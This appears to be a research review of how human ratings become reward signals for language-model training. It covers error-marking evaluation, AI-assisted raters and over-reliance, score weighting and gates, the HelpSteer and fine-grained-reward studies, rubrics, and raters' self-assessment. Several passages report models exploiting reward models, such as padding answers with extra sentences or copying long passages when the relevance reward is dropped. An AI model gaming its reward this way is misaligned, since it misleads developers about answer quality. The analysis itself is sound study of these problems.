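Specialists can mark each mistake and how serious it is instead of giving an overall score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested this method on translations in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment, roughly a sentence, and labelled the type and severity of each. A major error counted as 5 points, a minor one as 1 and a minor punctuation error as 0.1, while a segment too garbled to mark counted as 25. A segment with one major mistranslation and two slightly awkward phrases would therefore score 7, and a perfect one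 would score 0.

The translators had to identify a specific fault to mark a translation down. They judged ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some by people. Freitag and colleagues compared the results with the official scores from WMT, an annual translation competition, and with two sets of ratings on a plain scale from 0 to 6, one from crowdworkers and one from a separate group of professionals.

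The table shows how some of the ten English–German translations ranked, with 1 as the best.

| Translation | Official competition | Crowd, plain scale | Professionals, plain scale | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human translation P (freely reworded) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
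| eTranslation (machine) | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Online-B (machine) | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Translation P's ranking changed the most. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. The official raters ranked it last, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. However, the official English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, not crowdworkers.

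Crowdworkers provided the official scores for Chinese-to-English translation, and they ranked a human translation last of nine. Professionals who marked errors ranked the same translation second of ten, behind only the other human translation, which had no official score.

Professionals using the plain scale produced almost the same rankings as those marking errors, so much of the change came from who did the judging. Crowdworkers using that scale also saw less difference between translations. Their average scores for the English–German sets ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study of 11 languages in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did for both fluency and adequacy, possibly because the crowdworkers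 missed subtle differences.

Error marking added more information about individual segments, where the professionals' plain scores correlated with their error marks at only about 0.5. This matters for training because a reward model learns from individual answers, not from a system's average. But we can't tell from this disagreement which method was right, because Freitag and colleagues treated error marking as the standard and had no independent measure to check it against.

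Marking errors also produces separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Among the seven English–German machine systems, eTranslation had the best fluency score but came fourth for accuracy. These scores could help a developer see that the system's German read smoothly even where it was mistranslated.

The method is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need 951 segment ratings per system for English-to-German translation and 3,720 for Chinese-to-English. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), another translation study, had professionals mark errors for its main results but used a plain scale for secondary experiments because it was cheaper and faster. Trained specialists also differ in how strict they are. In the Chinese-to-English ratings, the harshest translator gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave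 3.50.

Translators can also compare every sentence with the original text. Most chatbot answers have no such original, so a specialist marking factual errors would have to know the subject or look up each claim.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

An AI system can do some of the searching or point out possible mistakes for the rater to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they could read a model's criticisms. They also found more of the flaws in deliberately misleading answers.

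McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

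The main danger is over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system. A rater who trusts a polished answer too much could also trust a polished fact-check too much.

Jain and colleagues varied how much of an AI fact-check raters could see. The AI system split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the system had low confidence, and its verdicts were right for 60.5% of them.

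| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | roughly 45% |

The last figure is an estimate from the other two in its row. Raters who saw the system's reasoning and verdicts followed them too often, so they became more accurate on sentences the system got right and less accurate on those it got wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations made raters more accurate on the sentences the system got right, and not measurably less accurate on the others.

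These percentages cover both true and false sentences, so they don't directly show how many more errors raters noticed. The evidence that quotations help is also weaker than their p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with none and only quotations had a statistically significant benefit overall. If none of the nine had worked and the tests were independent, there would still have been about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong.

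Practice seems to have helped about as much as the assistant. In a later round, when many raters had more experience, unassisted raters got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right. Adding quotations made no significant difference, and showing the system's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Every kind of assistance also made raters slower. Offering to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right didn't significantly raise overall accuracy.

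The assistant may be more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. When the AI system rated the sentences it was confident about and people rated the rest without help, overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the system alone. When people had search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. However, those ratings came from a later round than the unassisted ones, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Unassisted raters in the final round reached 90.3%.

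*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also suggests that explanations can make people too trusting. People who read a language model's explanation trusted and relied on AI answers more than people who had only the PDF, and this was associated with worse error detection.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a less direct form of help. On questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But they were mostly adopting the model's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

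Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into smaller parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that required searching and by 25 on questions about long passages, though each figure is based on few questions. It made no difference on tasks that involved spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

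The model was wrong and unassisted people were right on only 8.9% of all questions. These are the questions on which a human rater can correct the model, but the model's confidence predicted them poorly. Sending low-confidence questions to unassisted people raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the model alone.

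## How are separate scores combined into one training signal?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, so it needs one score per answer. If one answer is better written and another is more accurate, separate scores would favor different answers. Developers therefore usually combine the scores into one number. The developer, rather than each rater, then decides how much weight to give writing quality and accuracy, and can change the weights later without collecting new ratings.

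### Choosing the accuracy weight

In the two-answer example, the polished answer A gets 5 for writing and an average of 5 − 4d for accuracy, where d is the share of raters who notice its error. The plain answer B gets 3 for writing and 5 for accuracy. If accuracy has a weight of w and writing has a weight of 1 − w, the totals are:

A = 5 × (1 − w) + (5 − 4d) × w = 5 − 4dw

B = 3 × (1 − w) + 5 × w = 3 + 2w

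B therefore wins when

w > 2 / (2 + 4d)

If one rater in five notices the error, w must be above 0.71, but if nine in ten notice it, w only has to be above 0.36. This is the same condition that applied to overall scores, solved for w instead of d, but now the developer can raise w to compensate when few raters notice the error.

If nobody notices the error, both answers get 5 for accuracy, and no weight can put the more accurate answer ahead. A wins on its writing at any accuracy weight below 1, and the two tie at a weight of 1.

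The halo effect raises the threshold. If each point B loses for writing also lowers its accuracy score by h points, B wins only when w is above 1 / (1 + 2d − h).

| Detection rate d | Weight B needs with no halo effect | Weight B needs if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None is enough | None is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | None is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | None is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

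At a detection rate of 0.2 and an h of 0.5, B scores lower than A even if only accuracy counts, because B's plain writing lowers its accuracy rating by 1 point, while A's error lowers A's by only 0.8.

A high weight on accuracy also has drawbacks. At w = 0.71, a well-written answer scores only 0.57 higher than an equally accurate one rated two points lower for writing. If one rater in five wrongly sees an error in the better-written answer and gives it 1 for accuracy, that lead disappears. A model trained with a weight close to 1 also gets little reward for writing clearly.

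### Weighted sums, gates and separate reward models

The formula above is a weighted sum, which lets good writing make up for errors at a fixed rate. At w = 0.5, one extra point for writing cancels one lost point for accuracy. A gate prevents this when accuracy falls below a chosen level. For example, a developer could require an accuracy score of at least 4 before an answer gets any credit for its writing.

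Developers can also train a separate reward model for each quality. If every model scores the whole answer and the developer adds up the results, this is another weighted sum. But separate models can also score different amounts of text. For example, one might score each sentence for accuracy while another scores the whole answer for writing quality.

These methods can choose different winners. Suppose a model writes three answers to the same question:

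- Answer C is polished, but one of its three sentences is false. It gets 5 for writing and 3 for accuracy.
- Answer D is clumsy, but all three of its sentences are true. It gets 2 for writing and 5 for accuracy.
- Answer E rambles through nine sentences, two of them false. It gets 3 for writing and 3 for accuracy.

Each method gives writing and accuracy a weight of 0.5, and the gate requires an accuracy score of 4. The separate accuracy model adds 1 point for each true sentence and subtracts 1 for each false one, so C scores 1, D scores 3 and E scores 5.

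| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: polished, one error | **4.0** | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| D: clumsy, no errors | 3.5 | **3.5** | 2.5 |
| E: long, two errors | 3.0 | 1.5 | **4.0** |

C scores highest under the weighted sum because its writing outweighs its error. D scores highest under the gate because it is the only answer accurate enough to get credit for writing. E scores highest under the separate models, despite having the most errors, because every extra true sentence earns another point. A developer could prevent this by averaging the sentence scores instead of adding them, or by taking off points for irrelevant sentences.

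A gate suits subjects where errors could be dangerous, such as drug doses, but it still depends on raters noticing them. With a threshold of 4, answer A from the original example gets full credit for its writing unless more than a quarter of raters notice its mistake. False alarms can also do more harm near a threshold. If three raters in ten wrongly give B a 1 for accuracy, its average falls to 3.8 and it loses all credit for its writing.

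### HelpSteer's five scales

NVIDIA's researchers have published some of the most detailed evidence on separate scales. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, hired about 200 contractors in the United States to rate 37,120 answers written by one of the company's language models. Contractors gave each answer five scores from 0 to 4:

- helpfulness: how useful the answer is overall
- correctness: whether it is free of mistakes and covers everything the prompt asked for
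- coherence: whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition
- complexity: how advanced its language is
- verbosity: how wordy it is for the question

Coherence is the closest of these to writing quality. Correctness is broader than factual accuracy because it includes completeness. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the answer just copies the passage's first sentence. It gets 4 for coherence but 1 for correctness, although the copied sentence contains no error. A developer therefore can't tell from a low correctness score whether an answer is false or incomplete.

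The table shows how closely the other scales correlated with helpfulness in this dataset and in its successor, HelpSteer2.

| Scale | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.85, so correctness alone accounts for about 73% of the variation in helpfulness. All four scales together also account for 73%, so the other three explain almost none of the rest. If raters' helpfulness scores already reflect correctness this closely, a separate correctness scale provides little extra information.

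This seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues, who found that factual errors barely lowered overall scores. The contractors had more training, including a course and a test on 35 sample answers. But their definition of correctness also covers unfinished tasks and irrelevant replies, which are easy to notice and make an answer unhelpful whether or not it is true. A halo effect could also have strengthened the correlation between the two scores. We can't tell from the correlations how much each explanation contributed.

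The two HelpSteer2 figures, 0.94 and 0.50, also don't show how well raters separated correctness from coherence. With those values, the correlation between correctness and coherence could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.76.

### Training without a weight

Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer without combining its scores. Their method, SteerLM, gives the language model the scores as part of its instructions. They first trained a model to predict the scores people would give. They used it to label conversations from OpenAssistant, then trained Llama 2 70B to write each answer from the prompt and the labels. Afterwards, they asked the trained Llama 2 model for answers with a 4 on all five scales.

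Training with the labels improved the model's scores on two benchmarks. On MT Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, the model trained with labels scored 7.54. The same model trained on the same conversations without labels scored 6.29, and a version trained with RLHF on a different set of preferences scored 7.21. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true answers over false ones, the three versions scored 56.1%, 49.3% and 50.4%, respectively.

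These results show that the labels as a whole were useful, but not that the correctness scale made the model more truthful. The researchers repeated the training with one scale missing each time:

| Scale left out | MT Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 56.1% |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 57.5% |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 54.7% |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 53.8% |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 53.7% |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 52.2% |

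Truthfulness rose when Wang and colleagues left out helpfulness, and they suggest that training a model only to be helpful may make it less correct. But leaving out coherence, complexity or verbosity lowered the TruthfulQA score more than leaving out correctness did. If the correctness labels had been the main source of truthfulness, removing them should have lowered the score most. With only one result for each version, some of these small differences may be due to chance.

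### Weights and results in HelpSteer2

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that predict all five scores, then combined the predictions in a weighted sum. For the larger model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, they used:

score = 0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

The rating guidelines include two answers to a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema. One is a long list of treatments, with scores of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 on the five scales. The other says that eczema can be a sign of a tainted soul, and has scores of 1, 0, 3, 2 and 1. The formula would give 5.52 to the first and 2.29 to the second. The false answer's fairly good clarity raises its combined score, but its zero for correctness lowers it far more.

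How much a scale influences the total depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. Nearly all the answers in HelpSteer2 were coherent, with an average of 3.64 out of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.65. Correctness varied about twice as much, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Multiplying each weight by the scale's standard deviation gives 0.94 for correctness and 0.30 for coherence. A typical difference in correctness therefore changes the total about three times as much as a typical difference in coherence, although the weight on correctness is only 1.6 times as large.

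The researchers searched for the weights that scored highest on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons between a better and a worse answer. They reported a score of 92.0% on the same benchmark, so that figure is probably slightly too high. The exact weights made little difference, since using whole numbers lowered the score by 0.2 points and using only the predicted helpfulness lowered it by 1.0.

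The same Nemotron model did little better than guessing on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, so its good RewardBench score didn't mean that it could ignore style.

A high weight on correctness did not guarantee a more truthful language model. When the researchers trained Llama 3 70B with PPO, they weighted correctness at 0.80, helpfulness at 0.65 and coherence at 0.45 in the reward. The model's MT Bench score rose from 7.96 to 8.13, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. They suspect the cause was that the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

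Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a reward model, did better on the same test. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the higher helpfulness score, which raised its TruthfulQA score to 63.2%. Training on helpfulness alone can therefore improve truthfulness, at least when raters' helpfulness and correctness scores agree as closely as they did here.

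### Ratings or preferences?

After scoring the two answers, the HelpSteer2 raters also chose the one they preferred. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used these choices to compare reward models trained on ratings with ones trained on preferences. Both kinds were trained on the same prompts and answers, which removes a major weakness of earlier comparisons.

Raters couldn't call a tie. They rated one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry method that multiplies the penalty for each choice by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference was. In the earlier example, the penalty of 0.31 for a choice of A would rise to 0.94 if raters thought A was much better.

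| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All five scales | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness scale only | 93.0% |
| Preferences, without their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with their strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scale, then preferences with their strength | 93.7% |

A further adjustment raised the best result to 94.1%. Ratings and preferences were about equally useful on their own and more useful together. Preferences seem to add detail where the ratings are too coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

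The two formats agreed much better than in Bansal and colleagues' study, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness scores. This is partly because the same people filled in both parts of the form and probably avoided contradicting themselves. The researchers also removed outlying ratings before comparing the results.

The first two rows are less encouraging for separate scales, since training on helpfulness alone gave a slightly better result than training on all five. In the original HelpSteer2 study, using helpfulness alone lowered the score, but that study trained a model on all five scales and then ignored four of its predictions, while the later one trained a new model only on helpfulness. A model trained on one scale doesn't have to balance five goals, and its developer doesn't have to choose weights.

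However, the gap is small, and the five-scale model did better on RewardBench's difficult chat questions (85.5% versus 84.2%). The benchmark also covers safety, maths and programming, so its average is weak evidence of whether separate scales help with factual errors in polished writing.

The instructions for choosing a preference come close to a gate. They tell raters to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to let the higher priority decide any trade-off. Raters should choose "slightly better" only if the two answers are equally correct. But the gate isn't strict, because raters can also choose "much better" for major differences in readability and formatting. Raters also apply the priorities in their heads, so the developer can't check whether a particular choice followed them.

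### Rewards for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested separate reward models directly against an overall one. Their language model answered factual questions using passages that contained the answer. Crowdworkers marked three types of error in its answers, and the researchers trained a reward model for each type:

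| Type of error | Text that each reward covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| Facts that are wrong or that the passages don't support | A sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | The whole answer | 0.3 |

The first two models give 1 for text without an error and −1 for text with one, while the third scores how complete the answer is. In an example from the paper, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first claims that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy, and the answer gets another 0.3 for completeness.

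The total is 0.9, so the answer gets a positive reward even though its reply to the question is wrong. A gate might have given it no reward. Still, the rewards show which sentence to change. Correcting the first sentence would raise the total to 1.9. An overall reward model gives one number at the end, which doesn't show where the problem was.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second version of the language model on the same workers' preferences between pairs of whole answers. Human evaluators then judged both versions' answers to 200 new questions. The version trained with separate rewards made fewer factual errors and fewer errors of relevance and coherence. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest.

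The difference in overall quality was less clear. Evaluators preferred the version trained with separate rewards on 30.5% of questions (about 61) and the version trained on preferences on 24.5% (about 49), a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the version trained on preferences had an advantage in this comparison, because its reward came from the same kind of judgment.

This experiment changed two things at once, dividing the rewards by type and spreading them through the answer. A separate experiment on toxic language gives better evidence about spreading them out, because it used only one type of error. A score after each sentence reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a score at the end.

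Wu and colleagues also lowered the weight for relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, which raised accuracy's share of the total weight from 42% to 50%. The share of sentences that the accuracy model judged correct rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, and answers became about 46% longer, but the share of text judged relevant fell from 63.7% to 42.5%. Changing the weight clearly changed how the model wrote, whereas NVIDIA's researchers saw only small changes in RewardBench scores when they adjusted their weights.

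Removing a reward model had an even larger effect. Without the relevance model, the average answer length grew from 102 to 179, as the language model copied long stretches from the passages. The same problem made answer E win in the invented example. Without the accuracy model, answers became shorter and more direct but contained more invented facts.

These percentages should be treated with some caution because they come from the same reward models that trained the language model. The language model may have learned to match the reward models' mistakes as well as their correct judgments, and the accuracy model classified only 77.8% of sentences correctly. The workers were also given the relevant passages, unlike most people who rate chatbot answers.

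### Rubrics written for each prompt

Fixed scales ask the same questions about every answer. A rubric can instead list criteria for one particular prompt, and a person or a language model checks whether the answer meets each of them. Adding up the points gives the reward. For the earlier question about what to take for a cold, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Did the earlier reply meet it? |
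|---|---|---|
| Says to leave at least four hours between doses of paracetamol | 5 | No |
| Warns that cold and flu sachets may also contain paracetamol | 5 | No |
| Names a medicine that eases the symptoms | 2 | Yes |
| Is clear and well organised | 1 | Yes |

The reply gets 3 points out of 13, or 23%, compared with 83% when every claim counted equally. A rubric is still a weighted sum, but its author can give dangerous errors and omissions more weight. The author could also make a criterion a gate, so that any answer that fails it gets no points.

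Rubrics also reduce how much graders need to know about the subject. The rubric's author must know that some sachets contain paracetamol, but the grader only has to check whether the answer mentions it. This could help graders who would miss the problem on their own. However, a model can make a false claim that no criterion covers, and a grader who follows only the rubric would have no reason to deduct points for it.

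Rubrics haven't completely displaced fixed scales. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a way to steer a model's behaviour without training it, still uses HelpSteer as a test. The method is meant to make answers more helpful, more coherent and less wordy, but correctness isn't one of its targets. This shows that researchers still find the scales useful for testing, but it doesn't show whether developers still collect such ratings for training. Commercial practice is hard to judge because most developers publish few details of their preference data, as Wang and colleagues noted in 2024.

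### Do extra scales cost too much?

More scales give raters more to do, and inconsistent answers to the extra questions could make the training signal worse. Wu and colleagues argue that their detailed feedback cost no more than preferences, because workers took about six minutes per question and earned $1.65 for either task. However, the preference task covered four answers, while workers giving detailed feedback marked the errors in only one, so detailed feedback took about four times as long per answer. That time also included correcting the marked answer, so the figures don't show how long finding errors took by itself.

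Scales that need no fact-checking can be much cheaper. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.38 each ($0.76 for two) to rate an answer on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. They calculated that a worker rating one answer a minute would earn $22.80 an hour. At that speed, each of the five ratings takes 12 seconds, which would leave almost no time to look up a claim. Most of the cost of an accuracy scale comes from checking the facts rather than recording the rating.

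Whether a scale adds noise depends on what it measures. At the start of the HelpSteer2 project, raters agreed as much about correctness as about helpfulness, the overall score (kappa was 0.47 for both). They agreed much less about coherence (0.17), partly because nearly all the answers were coherent, which left few real differences to agree on. Zhang and colleagues' evaluators, a mix of people and language models, also disagreed most about style (conciseness and understandability).

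To improve agreement, Wang and colleagues required at least three raters per answer, clarified the instructions and removed unreliable raters. Agreement on correctness rose to 0.79 only after the researchers and their supplier excluded about half of all ratings. Some of that rise was automatic, because they kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings differed widely.

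Next to the correctness scale on the form, raters could mark whether they were very confident, somewhat confident or unsure. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to choose "unsure" if they couldn't verify key information.

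## How well do people judge their own expertise?

A rater who marks "unsure" on NVIDIA's form is telling the developer to trust that rating less. This helps only if ratings marked "unsure" are wrong more often than the others. Similarly, expertise flags help only if raters who say they know a subject catch more errors in it than raters who say they don't.

### Calibration and discrimination

Self-ratings can be accurate in two ways. Calibration is how closely self-ratings match actual performance. Discrimination is how well self-ratings separate more accurate people from less accurate ones, even if everyone's rating is too high. In this invented example, four raters each judge 100 claims as true or false. The last two columns show two possible sets of the raters' guesses about how many they got right.

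| Rater | Claims judged correctly | First set of guesses | Second set of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Ben | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| Carla | 70 | 90 | 65 |
| Dev | 80 | 100 | 65 |

In the first set, every guess is 20 too high, so calibration is poor. But ranking the raters by their guesses gives the right order, so discrimination is perfect. In the second set, the guesses are off by only 10 on average and their mean is exactly right, but they can't be used to tell which raters to trust.

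A developer deciding whose accuracy ratings to trust mainly needs discrimination, meaning self-assessments that rank the raters correctly. The developer could mix in gold questions, which are items with a known answer, to find out that the first group overestimates by 20 and correct for it. But no correction can recover the order of the raters from four identical guesses.

Calibration matters more if the form has only a box to tick. Suppose the box is labelled "I can judge at least 70% of claims in this subject correctly". With the first set of guesses, all four raters would tick it, although only Carla and Dev should, so the box would not distinguish between them and the other two. A scale with several levels would have kept the raters in order.

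A group can also be well calibrated on average while many of its members are far off. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, studied 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their mark out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam. Students earned a bonus point for coming within three marks. On average, they predicted 38.6 and got 39.8. But individual students missed in both directions, and their errors had a standard deviation of 13 marks.

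### How closely do self-ratings follow ability?

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities*, combined 22 meta-analyses comparing people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or evaluations by teachers and supervisors. The average correlation was 0.29, and 21 of the 22 meta-analyses found one between 0.09 and 0.39. These correlations measure discrimination, or how well self-ratings separate more able people from less able ones. As Zell and Krizan point out, they can't show whether people overrate or underrate themselves. A correlation stays the same if everyone adds 20 points to their self-rating.

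A correlation of 0.29 is useful but weak. If self-ratings and ability both follow a bell curve and are related in a straight line, the person with the higher self-rating is the more able one in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose a group of raters judges 60% of claims correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between raters. Keeping only the half with the higher self-ratings would discard half the raters but raise the average only to about 62%.

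The correlation between self-rated and measured ability varies widely by skill. It was 0.63 for language skills, 0.33 for academic ability, 0.22 for medical skills and 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as reading other people's expressions. Zell and Krizan think feedback explains much of this variation. People who speak a foreign language get constant feedback on it, but people who think they have spotted a lie rarely find out whether it was one. Raters, too, often submit a verdict and never hear whether it was right.

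The synthesis also compared conditions that might help people judge themselves:

| Condition | Correlation | Opposite condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating of a specific ability | 0.28 | Self-rating of a general ability | 0.18 |
| Performance measured by an objective test | 0.30 | Performance judged by another person | 0.22 |
| Familiar task | 0.32 | Unfamiliar task | 0.26 |
| Simple task | 0.32 | Highly complex task | 0.20 |
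| Self-rating after the task | 0.29 | Self-rating before the task | 0.27 |

These differences are only rough guides. The figures for familiarity and complexity come from two meta-analyses each, and Zell and Krizan didn't test any of the differences for statistical significance. Some of the differences may also reflect noise, since a supervisor's opinion is a less reliable measure of performance than a test score. In ten meta-analyses that reported correlations both with and without a correction for such noise, the correction raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35.

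The last row is surprising, because people should learn something about how good they are at a task by doing it. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's opinion of themselves affects how hard a task feels, so those who think they are good at it find it easier than others who do equally well. If so, moving a general question about expertise from the start of a rating session to the end would make little difference.

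Checking a long answer about an unfamiliar subject is a complex task on which raters get little feedback. Self-ratings followed ability least closely on tasks like this, so the correlation of 0.29 may overstate how closely a general expertise flag would match raters' actual ability.

### Do the weakest raters overrate themselves most?

Expertise flags would fail badly if the raters who miss errors also failed to notice that they don't know the subject. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who lack knowledge or skill often don't realise it. They tested psychology students at Cornell University on humour, logical reasoning and English grammar, then asked them how well they had done. The quarter of students with the lowest scores greatly overestimated their performance, while the top quarter judged theirs much more accurately.

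Kruger and Dunning explained this as a dual burden. People who lack a skill perform badly, and they also lack what they need to recognise a bad performance. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence. Psychologists now call this pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect.

The same pattern can appear even if weak performers have no special blindness. Suppose that everyone estimates their percentile, the share of people they outperform, by the same rule:

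self-estimate = 65 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50)

In this model, a person of median ability places themselves at the 65th percentile, somewhat above average. Self-estimates follow ability only weakly, with a slope of 0.3, so someone who is 10 percentile points better rates themselves only 3 points higher.

| True percentile | Self-estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54 | 42 too high |
| 38 | 61 | 23 too high |
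| 62 | 69 | 7 too high |
| 88 | 76 | 12 too low |

All of these people follow the same rule, and they are equally good at translating ability into a self-estimate. But because their estimates cluster around 65, the estimates are furthest from the truth for people near the bottom. On a graph, the weakest people would look wildly overconfident and the strongest would look modest. Statisticians call this pull towards the average regression to the mean. Magnus and Peresetsky describe a simulation by Ackerman and colleagues that produced much the same graph from random numbers with a correlation of 0.19.

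Luck on the test can make low scorers look more overconfident than they are. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala object that the typical study "double-dips", in the words of a reply to them in The Psychologist, by using one test score both to sort people into groups and to check their self-estimates. A student who is usually at the 40th percentile, and says so, might have a bad day and finish at the 20th. The student would land in the bottom group and appear to overestimate by 20 points, although the estimate was exactly right. The bottom group will contain more than its share of unlucky people, and the top group more than its share of lucky ones. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people with one test and checking their self-estimates against another.

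Magnus and Peresetsky offer a third explanation, based on the ends of the scale. A student who scores 95 can't predict a mark more than 5 points too high, but could easily go 15 points too low. The opposite applies to a student who scores 5. They conclude that these limits fully explain the pattern in their exam data, without any psychological explanation. The limits probably explain only part of it. They do push errors in the right direction, but only 14% of the marks were above 60, so few students were near the top of the scale. The version of their model that fits the pattern best also assumes errors with a standard deviation of about 30 marks, more than twice the 13 that they observed.

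### What remains of the Dunning–Kruger effect?

If people with little ability are especially bad at judging themselves, their self-estimates should show a pattern that the formula above can't produce. They might scatter more widely than those of strong performers, or the line linking ability to self-estimates might bend. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for both patterns in 929 members of the public who had rated their own intelligence and taken a reasoning test, and found neither. The errors were about equally large at every level of ability, and the line was almost perfectly straight.

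In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) thinks the two researchers may have missed the effect because of how they converted the self-ratings. Participants compared themselves with other people on a scale from 1 to 25, which the researchers converted to IQ scores from 40 to 160. A rating of 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Hiller thinks someone who chooses 20 out of 25 probably means they are at about the 80th percentile, an IQ of roughly 112.

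The choice of conversion changes who seems mistaken. For example, if someone with an IQ of 84.5 chooses 10 on the scale, Gignac and Zajenkowski's conversion gives a self-rating of 85, which is nearly perfect, while Hiller's gives about 96, which is 11.5 points too high. For people near the top, the original conversion makes overestimates look larger. Both effects would help hide extra errors among the weakest. However, Hiller didn't reanalyse the data, and his alternative assumes that people treat such a scale as a set of percentiles.

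Rating forms have a similar problem. Two raters who know equally much about a subject may score their knowledge differently on a scale from 1 to 5. One may choose 4 because they know more than most people, while the other may reserve 4 for people who could teach the subject.

More recent studies disagree about whether the effect exists. In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Gignac (2024) analysed tests of grammar and logical reasoning from two samples of about 3,500 people each. The weakest participants overestimated themselves by at most 7 to 9 percentile points more than a straight line would predict. This applied to only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people in each sample, all of whom scored no better than chance.

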